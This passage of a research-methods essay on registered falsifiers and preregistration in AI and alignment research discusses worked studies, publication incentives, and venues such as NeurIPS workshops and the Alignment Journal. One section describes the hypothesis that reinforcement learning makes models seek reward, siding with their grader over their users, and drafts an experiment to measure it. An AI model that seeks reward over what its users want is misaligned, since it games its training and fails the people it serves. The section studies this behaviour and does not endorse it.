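The most useful falsifier concerned restoring the rule. If the frequency of supporting examples controls whether a rule survives, adding enough of them to the web text should bring the rule back. Li and Sreedhar added them at up to three times their density in the children's stories, and the rule did not recover in any run. When the densities matched, supporting examples outnumbered opposing ones by 3,565 to 1 for the added names, compared with about 8 to 1 in the stories, where the rule survives. This met the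 falsifier's condition, and Li and Sreedhar accepted the result. They now conclude that changing the frequency can destroy a rule but cannot restore it, and this asymmetry is one of the paper's main findings.

The falsifier for the mechanism also triggered, but with less effect. The registered claim was that every model trained on web text would end below 50% on the test, and one ended at 77%. Li and Sreedhar kept the displacement explanation because a separate prediction about it passed. In both runs where their measurement worked, the model's internal preference switched from "she" to "he" within 100 steps of the collapse in its answers. Their decision is reasonable, since one rule surviving in one run doesn't show that displacement never happens. But it means the registered falsifier tested a stronger claim than the one they cared about.

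### Two failed predictions and a falsifier that did not trigger

The critical-frequency theory had the opposite problem. It was an attempt to explain which rules survive by comparing the evidence for a rule with the evidence for the competing habit:

support ratio = (examples supporting the rule + 1) / (examples supporting the habit + 1)

Li and Sreedhar registered two predictions, and both failed. The first was that within each set of web runs, rules with higher ratios would end with higher accuracy. The correlation was +0.8 in one set and −0.5 in the other two, each based on only three or four rules. The second was that the two gender rules, which collapse on web text, would have the lowest ratios. Their ratio was 6.94, while two rules that survived had lower ratios, 2.50 for a rule about "a" and "an" and 4.85 for a rule about negation. This is the reverse of the order the theory required.

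The falsifier still did not trigger, because it required a more extreme pattern. In a single set of runs, the two rules with the lowest ratios had to survive while the two with the highest ratios collapsed. If the ratio had nothing to do with survival and two of four rules survived, this complete reversal would happen by chance only one time in six. With three rules it could not happen at all, because the middle rule would be in both pairs and would have to both survive and collapse.

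By the earlier formula, a falsifier with a one-in-six chance of triggering raises the theory's odds by a factor of only 1.2 when it does not trigger. Two failed predictions easily outweigh that. Li and Sreedhar say the qualitative account survives and its quantitative form does not, but the falsifier gives the qualitative account very little support.

After the failures, Li and Sreedhar found that their counter was faulty because it recognised a girl's name only if the model's vocabulary stored the name as a single unit. It found no such names in the web text. Some of the ratios that decided the predictions rested on as few as five examples. A simpler counter gave ratios of 0.46 and 0.50 for the two gender rules. These were the only values below 1 in either collection of text, as the theory required.

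This is a small example of the Duhem–Quine problem. The counter was broken, so the failures are weak evidence against the theory. But Li and Sreedhar looked for a fault only after the predictions failed, and the replacement counter is one of many they might have tried. They handled this well by leaving the two failures on the record and not counting the new ratios as a success. A registered check, such as a minimum of 100 examples for each rule, would have caught the fault before it affected the results.

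They plan to test the revised theory on 18 models that they have trained with new seeds but not yet examined. That will be a weak test of the new counter because the models learned from the same text, so the ratios will be the same as before and the gender rules will probably collapse again. A stronger test would use new text or new rules, with the ratios calculated before training.

The falsifier about timing had a different weakness. To test whether their added examples had arrived too late, Li and Sreedhar put them all before the point of collapse. The rule still did not recover in any of the three runs. But the falsifier also required their measure of the model's internal preference to work in at least two runs, and it worked in only one, so the falsifier could not trigger whatever else happened. The paper's summary table lists it as "silent", with a note explaining the problem. Researchers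 should report such cases separately, because a falsifier that could not trigger does not support the theory.

### The kill ledger

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) includes a "kill ledger" of failed predictions and registered criteria that went against the project. The project tried to forecast when a small language model would acquire induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. To do this, Howe watched for the earlier appearance of a component that attends to the previous word. Across 30 models, the time when this component appeared correlated with the time when induction appeared at 0.977. The component typically appeared 975 steps before induction, about 15% of the training run.

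Howe's results met four kill criteria. In one set of grokking experiments, no method could give warnings while keeping false alarms to 5%. Settings tuned on one task did not transfer to another. A promising method that needed no labelled data turned out to be detecting Howe's own changes to the training process. Finally, Howe had looked for a single training setting that controlled the 975-step gap, but halving either the learning rate or the amount of data per step more than doubled it.

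These criteria mostly ruled out particular methods, not the broader claim. Howe then narrowed the claim or repaired the method. Such changes can improve a theory, but they can also be a way to avoid ever admitting it is wrong. As with Neptune, the test is whether the change leads to a new prediction that could fail.

Howe's replacement for the fixed gap barely meets that standard. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning came. Howe labelled this exploratory, registered a range of 1.11 to 1.36, and trained five models at a new learning rate. All five fell within the range. This is encouraging, but five out of five would happen about a third of the time even if the true success rate were 80%.

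Another entry concerns a badly chosen measure. Howe had registered a comparison based only on correlation, and a simple rule based on the model's training loss tied at 0.977. But the rule typically gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was detecting the change as it happened. Howe recorded the comparison as a failure and now also reports the amount of warning. The new measure is better suited to forecasting, and because the old one is on the record, readers can judge for themselves whether the switch was justified.

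The closest thing to a falsifier for the main idea was a test on public models. Howe registered that the idea would fail if induction appeared before the component expected to precede it in either of two new model families. The component came first in both. The ledger contains no equivalent result that would have ended the whole project. A broad claim such as "emergence can be forecast" may be too vague to have one, unlike the narrower claim that this component always appears first.

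### A draft falsifier for a theory of reward seeking

The theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published this month by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, would be a good candidate for a registered falsifier. The paper presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its answers, and researchers worry that the model may come to seek the reward itself instead of doing what its users want. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

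An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis that sufficiently varied training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is rare at first. Under this hypothesis, the rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be.

Researchers can already score quantitative predictions of this kind. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an equation, borrowed from population genetics, that predicts how common a behaviour will become from its frequency before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Its authors fitted one constant to a single run and compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 runs.

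A suitable measure of reward seeking also exists. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models on invented documents about what their grader likes and what another authority, such as their users, likes. They then tested which one the models tried to please after different amounts of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), forum user vigji tried this on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the increase in reward seeking that the original researchers had reported. This hardly tests the prediction about variety, because vigji did not compare more varied with less varied training. Supporters of the theory could also say that Olmo's training was too narrow, and nobody had agreed beforehand how much variety would be enough.

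The draft below is this reference's own example, not one from van der Weij or the other authors. It would become a registered falsifier only if someone who holds the theory accepted its terms before the runs began.

| Part | Draft terms |
|---|---|
| Claim | With computing power fixed, more varied reinforcement learning increases reward seeking |
| Measure | The percentage of test choices in which the model sides with its grader over its users, after training minus before; half of the documents swap what the two prefer |
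| Range | One open model, trained on 1, 4, 16 or 64 kinds of environment, with ten runs at each level and the same computing power in every run |
| Threshold | The falsifier triggers if the 95% confidence interval for the increase per fourfold rise in variety lies entirely below two percentage points |
| Checks | The measure detects a model deliberately trained to please its grader; rewards rise at all four levels; the standard error is below 0.6 points |
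| Excuses ruled out | The environments were too similar; the model was too small; training was too short; the model thought about reward too rarely at the start |

Swapping the preferences matters because a model might already favor whatever the documents say the grader likes. The researchers would choose the environments for each run at random so that an unusually easy one could not determine the result. If any check failed, they would report that the falsifier could not trigger.

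The threshold of two points is a placeholder. The framework's supporters should derive the figure from their own equations, because a prediction that variety "favours" reward seeking is compatible with an effect too small for any experiment to detect. The toy model links the amount of variety needed to how often the model initially thinks about reward, so to rule out the last excuse, supporters would also have to measure this in the starting model beforehand and confirm that 64 environments should be enough.

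These terms would make the test reasonably severe. Suppose the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of four points. The standard error of the increase would then be about 0.57 points. If variety had no effect, the falsifier would trigger about 94% of the time. If each fourfold rise in variety added two points or more, it would trigger at most 2.5% of the time. If it did not trigger, the odds of a two-point effect over no effect would rise by a factor of about 17, compared with 1.2 for the critical-frequency theory.

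If the falsifier triggered, supporters would have to give up the prediction about variety for models of this kind and say which step in its derivation failed. They could reasonably keep the framework's method of measuring training pressures, which Apollo Research reports testing separately. They could also argue that much larger models behave differently, but they would need to register a new range and threshold before testing them.

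## Effects on incentives and publication

A theorist who registers a falsifier may have to withdraw a claim that a rival who registered nothing could keep. Few researchers will accept that risk without a reward. That reward depends largely on whether editors and readers commit to valuing the work before or after they see the result.

### Rewards before and after the result

Suppose a researcher asks whether weight decay makes a small network store more features. A paper with a positive result is worth 1 unit to their career, and a null result is worth 0.2, because editors often reject null results. One planned analysis has a 30% chance of a positive result, and searching through other defensible analyses raises the chance to 70%. On average, the planned analysis is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the search is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76.

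| Publishing route | Planned analysis | Search for a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paper | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Binding preregistration | 0.44 | Ruled out |
| Registered report, once the journal accepts the plan | 1 | Ruled out, and would gain nothing |

A binding preregistration stops the researcher from searching for a positive result, but the editor can still reject a null one, so the researcher loses 0.32 units by registering. The researcher would benefit only if readers valued a registered positive result about twice as highly as an unregistered one. With a registered report, the journal commits to publishing before the result is known, so in the example the paper is worth the same whatever the result. The numbers are invented, and a null paper will usually attract fewer citations even with guaranteed publication, so the researcher would still have some incentive to search for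 a positive result.

Preregistration alone doesn't guarantee that researchers report everything they planned. Maziarz cites a finding that researchers failed to report all of their registered hypotheses in about half of preregistered psychology experiments.

Null results seem to go largely unpublished in parts of machine learning. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning fails to outperform standard methods. Registered reports could help with both problems, because reviewers could insist on a strong baseline before anyone ran the comparison, and the journal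 would publish the result even if machine learning did worse.

### Publishing without an editor

Much alignment research appears on forums such as LessWrong or on the preprint server arXiv, where no editor rejects null results. Researchers who can already post whatever they like gain little from a promise to publish their work.

Null results can still go unreported or unnoticed, because researchers choose what to write up and readers choose what to read. A failed experiment may take a week to write up properly and attract few readers. The scarce rewards are attention, grants and jobs, so the people who control them would have to commit to a study before seeing its results, as an editor does with a registered report. For example, a funder could approve a plan and make the final payment when the researcher reports the registered test, whatever the result.

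A public registry can also help when no editor is involved. If a researcher registers a study and posts nothing for a year, readers can ask what happened.

### The NeurIPS workshops

Machine-learning researchers have tried registered reports on a small scale. In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) announced a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, after a smaller trial in computer vision. They argued that the usual incentive to "beat the state of the art" leads researchers to omit negative results, which other groups then waste time rediscovering. They called the format preregistration, but it was closer to a registered report.

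The final volume, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contains 23 papers with results. At least one project presented at the workshop, on hostile agents in a type of multi-player game, has no paper in the volume. Neither the volume nor the workshop's schedule gives the number of accepted proposals, so the completion rate for 2020 is unclear.

The workshop's website for the following year, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, describes the procedure. Authors submitted a proposal of up to five pages, without confirmatory experiments, by 19 September 2021. Reviewers had about a week to read the proposals, authors had another week to reply, and the organisers announced their decisions on 22 October. Authors presented their plans at the workshop in December and had until 7 May 2022 to submit the results. In the second round of review, reviewers were to check that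 authors had tried in good faith to carry out the proposed experiments.

The organisers of the 2021 NeurIPS pre-registration workshop accepted ten proposals, but only three have papers in the final volume, according to the computer-science bibliography dblp (*2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual*, 2021). The accepted proposal closest to interpretability, on measuring how well methods identify the features that matter to a network's output, was among the seven without a paper. By comparison, most confirmatory studies on the Edinburgh parapsychology registry had posted results.

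The other seven teams may have run out of time, published elsewhere or lost interest after a null result. Whatever the reasons, the low completion rate shows that a registered report doesn't ensure that authors finish, even though the publisher has committed to publishing their results. If teams with null results were more likely to drop out, the finished papers would have the publication bias that the workshop was meant to prevent.

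Albanie, Henriques and colleagues called the 2020 pilot successful in *The pre-registration workshop*, their proposal for the 2021 workshop, and reported several requests to repeat it. They wrote this before the second round lost most of its papers. The organisers also summarised the positive and negative results from earlier years in a talk, according to the abstract of NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021). They don't seem to have published those figures in writing, although a count of null results would have been the most useful evidence from the workshops.

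### Why registered reports are rare in AI

In a column written a few years ago for the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen checked the websites of the top 20 AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that some computer science venues have since adopted the format, but it still lists limited acceptance by journals as a drawback.

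Gundersen gives several reasons why the format suits some AI research poorly. Theoretical work has no experiment to register, and exploratory work has no hypothesis yet. An extra round of review slows researchers racing to publish a new idea. Most AI conferences also have a single annual deadline, which leaves no time to review a plan and then the results. A conference with several review cycles could review the plan in one cycle and the paper in a later one, but Gundersen worries that some authors would miss the last deadline and leave a published plan without results. This is close to what happened with most of the 2021 NeurIPS proposals.

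Gundersen still thinks that AI journals should offer registered reports for confirmatory experiments. An earlier survey by Gundersen and a colleague found that 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental, so the prevalence of theory can't explain why the format is so rare. But theory makes up a much larger share of alignment research than of AI research in general, and registered reports would have little to offer theoretical work.

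### A registry that its author advised against

The most direct proposal within alignment is Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, which describes a registry for research plans, linked to a venue that would welcome negative and neutral results. Ideally, researchers who registered a plan would be guaranteed publication, which would make the scheme a kind of registered report.

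Scher expected two main benefits. Researchers could avoid repeating failed experiments, and automated systems could read thousands of small studies to forecast how AI models will behave. The second was speculative when Scher proposed it but is more practical now that language models can search and summarise large collections of papers.

A database of failed experiments is useful only if the experiments were run competently, because researchers learn almost nothing about a technique from a badly run test of it. The database would therefore need reviewers, and Scher doubted that reviewing submissions was a good use of their time. A registry could also affect what people study. It could keep them from all trying the same bad first idea, or it could draw them towards whatever others had already registered.

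Scher came to oppose the idea because of its costs and its low chance of success, and nobody seems to have built the registry. In the post, Scher suggests cheaper measures, such as having respected researchers argue publicly for negative results or paying small grants to people who write them up. Such grants would make it easier to report a failure. But a researcher who applies after the experiment already knows the result, so the grants would discourage the search for a positive result less than an advance commitment would.

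Experience with other venues for negative results suggests that having a place to publish isn't enough. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call for publishing more negative results in machine learning, but note that one journal devoted to them saw little activity. If hiring committees and funders ignore a venue, authors have little reason to write for it.

### The Alignment Journal

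The Alignment Journal, a journal for alignment research announced in 2026, will give the field an editor who could make such commitments. According to its launch announcement, it will initially concentrate on conceptual and theoretical work, including the theory of agents, formal safety proofs and the theoretical basis of interpretability, but will also take experiments that inform those subjects. Reviewers will judge papers mainly on whether they are sound and deepen understanding, which could in principle favour an informative null result over an uninformative success.

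The Alignment Journal tentatively plans to pay reviewers and have them write an abstract that explains a paper's contribution and caveats. Paying reviewers would make registered reports easier to run, since finding qualified people to assess plans is one of the format's main difficulties. As of its most recent update, the journal was inviting selected authors to submit work and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

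The journal doesn't appear to have adopted preregistration or registered reports. When a reader asked whether it would accept papers based on their experimental set-up, managing editor Jess Riedel replied that the editorial board would decide, but that it was probably a low priority. Riedel expected foundational research to be less vulnerable to publication bias than experimental psychology or economics, and compared the proposal to preregistering papers in numerical mathematics. Riedel also asked to hear from anyone who thought publication bias was a serious problem in alignment.

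Riedel's comparison fits proofs and single worked examples, but not claims about how often a pattern appears or whether it carries over to language models. The journal's scope includes some papers that make such claims, and it could offer registered reports for only those papers.

Another reply in the same discussion pointed out that a journal can't do much about selective reporting by itself, because authors can publish elsewhere if it requires registration. Economists partly overcame this problem because the American Economic Association controls several leading journals, and in January 2018 it began requiring authors to register field experiments. A new alignment journal has no comparable influence, and its authors can post on a forum instead.

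The organisers also said they had no plans yet to support replications of empirical work, because they wanted to keep the initial scope narrow and theoretical. One of them argued that replications matter less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, but was open to accepting them if the editorial board agreed. That argument is fair for rerunning someone's code with the same settings, but not for testing a result on a new architecture, as Truong did.

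### Registering a design that will disagree

Maziarz argues that a field could still fill up with contradictory results even if every researcher registered a perfect plan and followed it. The premises are that researchers gain by reporting something different from earlier work and that results depend on small choices of design and analysis. A researcher can therefore choose a design likely to give a new answer, register it and follow it exactly, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking".

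A drug company, for example, might follow its registered plan exactly but design the trial to enrol only the patients it has found benefit most. The plan might also specify a sugar pill as the placebo instead of one that mimics the drug's side effects. Maziarz suggests that a more convincing placebo could produce a larger response in the control group and so make the drug look less effective.

For the first premise, Maziarz cites the economist Robert Goldfarb, who suggested in 1997 that once journals have published a positive result, their editors become more interested in papers that contradict it. In medicine, early replications contradict the original findings more often than expected by chance. For the second premise, Maziarz notes that there are nearly 7,000 ways to analyse a brain-imaging experiment. Maziarz also cites an analysis of 19 social-science studies, which found that results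 varied about as much with the design as with the statistical analysis.

The second premise clearly applies to toy models, where a different activation function can change the result. Pre-hacking is also easier with toy models than in medicine. A drug company has to guess which design will produce the result it wants, but a toy-model researcher can try dozens of designs in an afternoon and register the one that disagrees with an earlier paper.

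The evidence for the first premise is weaker. Alignment researchers are rewarded for new ideas, but nobody seems to have measured whether they are rewarded for contradicting one another. Some incentives may favor agreement instead. One commenter on the Alignment Journal's announcement recalled complaints that safety researchers select the most alarming failures, which would produce too much agreement. But a journal that doesn't publish replications gives researchers a reason to change the design whenever they revisit a question.

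Suppose 20 teams each register a different design for the weight-decay study, with ten seeds per group. As before, chance gives each measured difference a standard deviation of about 0.22 features. If weight decay had no effect in any design, we would expect one significant result among the 20. Now suppose its true effect varies across designs, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.22 features. Each team then has a 17% chance of a significant result, so we would expect about three, with increases and decreases equally likely.

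Running more seeds would produce more contradictions. With 40 seeds per group, each team's chance of a significant result rises to 38%, and we would expect seven or eight such results in total. Most would be real effects of weight decay in particular designs. Readers would be mistaken only if they treated each result as a claim about small networks in general.

The calculation supports Maziarz's conclusion that registration alone won't give a field consistent findings. It doesn't show that registration is useless, and Maziarz accepts that registration makes p-hacking harder and somewhat reduces publication bias. Maziarz suggests, among other alternatives, reporting the results of many defensible analyses. A single toy-model team could do the same for all 20 designs.

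Registered reports would weaken the incentive to pre-hack, since the journal accepts a paper before anyone knows whether it contradicts earlier work, but reviewers might still prefer unusual designs. *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (2026) proposes that a leading software-engineering conference have several teams carry out the same plan. Once the conference accepted a plan, anyone could run it, with a head start for the people who wrote it. This would keep teams from changing the design to get a different answer, but if the original design were unrepresentative, every team would repeat the same mistake.

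### Delay, scooping and secrecy

Plain preregistration takes little time. The students who tried Hofman and colleagues' form completed both parts and trained a model in a single session, although they had a simplified task and some help. In psychology, van den Akker and colleagues did not find that preregistered studies took longer to publish.

A registered report takes longer because the authors have to wait for reviewers to assess their plan. For the 2021 NeurIPS workshop, 33 days passed between the proposal deadline and the decisions. That wait would make a one-week toy-model project take nearly six weeks. It would matter much less for an expensive training run that lasts months, where reviewers' advice is also most valuable because it arrives before the authors have spent the money. The Alignment Journal hopes to get papers from submission to publication in about a month, which would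 be hard if reviewers had to assess both a plan and the results.

Some researchers fear that a competitor will copy a registered plan. A student in Hofman and colleagues' study raised this worry, and the researchers replied that authors can file a dated plan and choose when to make it public. A private plan protects the idea and can later help show who had it first. But avoiding duplicated work was one of the benefits Scher hoped for, and other people can't use a plan for this while it is private.

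Registration poses a further problem for safety research, because some plans describe how to make a model behave dangerously. Scher pointed out that leaving such studies out of a registry might not hide them, since a novice could notice the gap and work out what was missing. Scher also doubted this objection, because it would count against any clear map of the field. A more practical problem is that if a researcher registers a study, finds something dangerous and decides not to publish, others could infer from the silence that the experiment worked.

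Registering only a hash would keep a sensitive plan secret, but it would also hide any rival plans. A trusted organisation could hold the full plans privately and confirm how many there were. This arrangement would suit large AI companies better than independent researchers, who may not have access to such an organisation.

Independent researchers also have no paid time for writing plans and waiting for reviews, and often no colleagues who have been through the process. Yet they may have the most to gain from a registered report. Gundersen cites interviews in which researchers described the format as most valuable for young scientists, who get advice early and can list an accepted paper before finishing the project. A compulsory two-stage review could still be a large burden for someone without a university post, unlike a plain registration form, which is a small one.

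### What experimental economists think

*Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2023 survey of 519 experimental economists. No comparable survey of alignment researchers seems to exist, but economists are a useful comparison because many of them also generate their own data. Of the respondents, 66% viewed preregistration favourably and about 23% unfavourably, and 86% had preregistered at least one study. Support among experimental economists overall may be lower, since Imai and colleagues warn that respondents may like the practice more than their colleagues do.

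Over 80% of economists with a very unfavourable view of preregistration had preregistered at least once. The most common reasons for registering were to signal credibility and to satisfy leading journals, which suggests that adoption depends heavily on external rewards. Alignment researchers who post on forums have no journal requirements to meet, so we should expect fewer of them to register even if they hold similar opinions.

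Preregistration is also common among economists who can collect new data fairly easily. Among economists who had never run a field experiment, 81% had preregistered a study, compared with 95% of those who had. Repeating a laboratory or online experiment still costs far more than rerunning a small network, but the figures suggest that researchers adopt registration even when they can repeat their experiments.

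Survey respondents' main reasons for not preregistering were the need to explore the data and the time preregistration takes. Many also expected it to reduce creativity and the amount of research, but the survey did not measure whether either had fallen. Fewer than a quarter wanted their professional association to make preregistration compulsory, while over three-quarters wanted it to publish guidelines.

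In a survey by Imai and colleagues, economists placed more trust in a significant result if the researcher had registered the test. Plain preregistration needs this reward to compete with an unregistered search. In the earlier example, a registered positive result had to be worth about twice as much as an unregistered one, but the survey doesn't show whether the real premium is that large.

People who register badly also get the premium unless readers check their plans. About 70% of the economists said they look at registered plans at least some of the time when reviewing a paper. The retraction of Protzko and colleagues' paper shows that reviewers can miss a false claim of preregistration even at a leading journal. On a forum, nobody has the job of checking, so an author could gain trust by linking to a plan that no reader opens.
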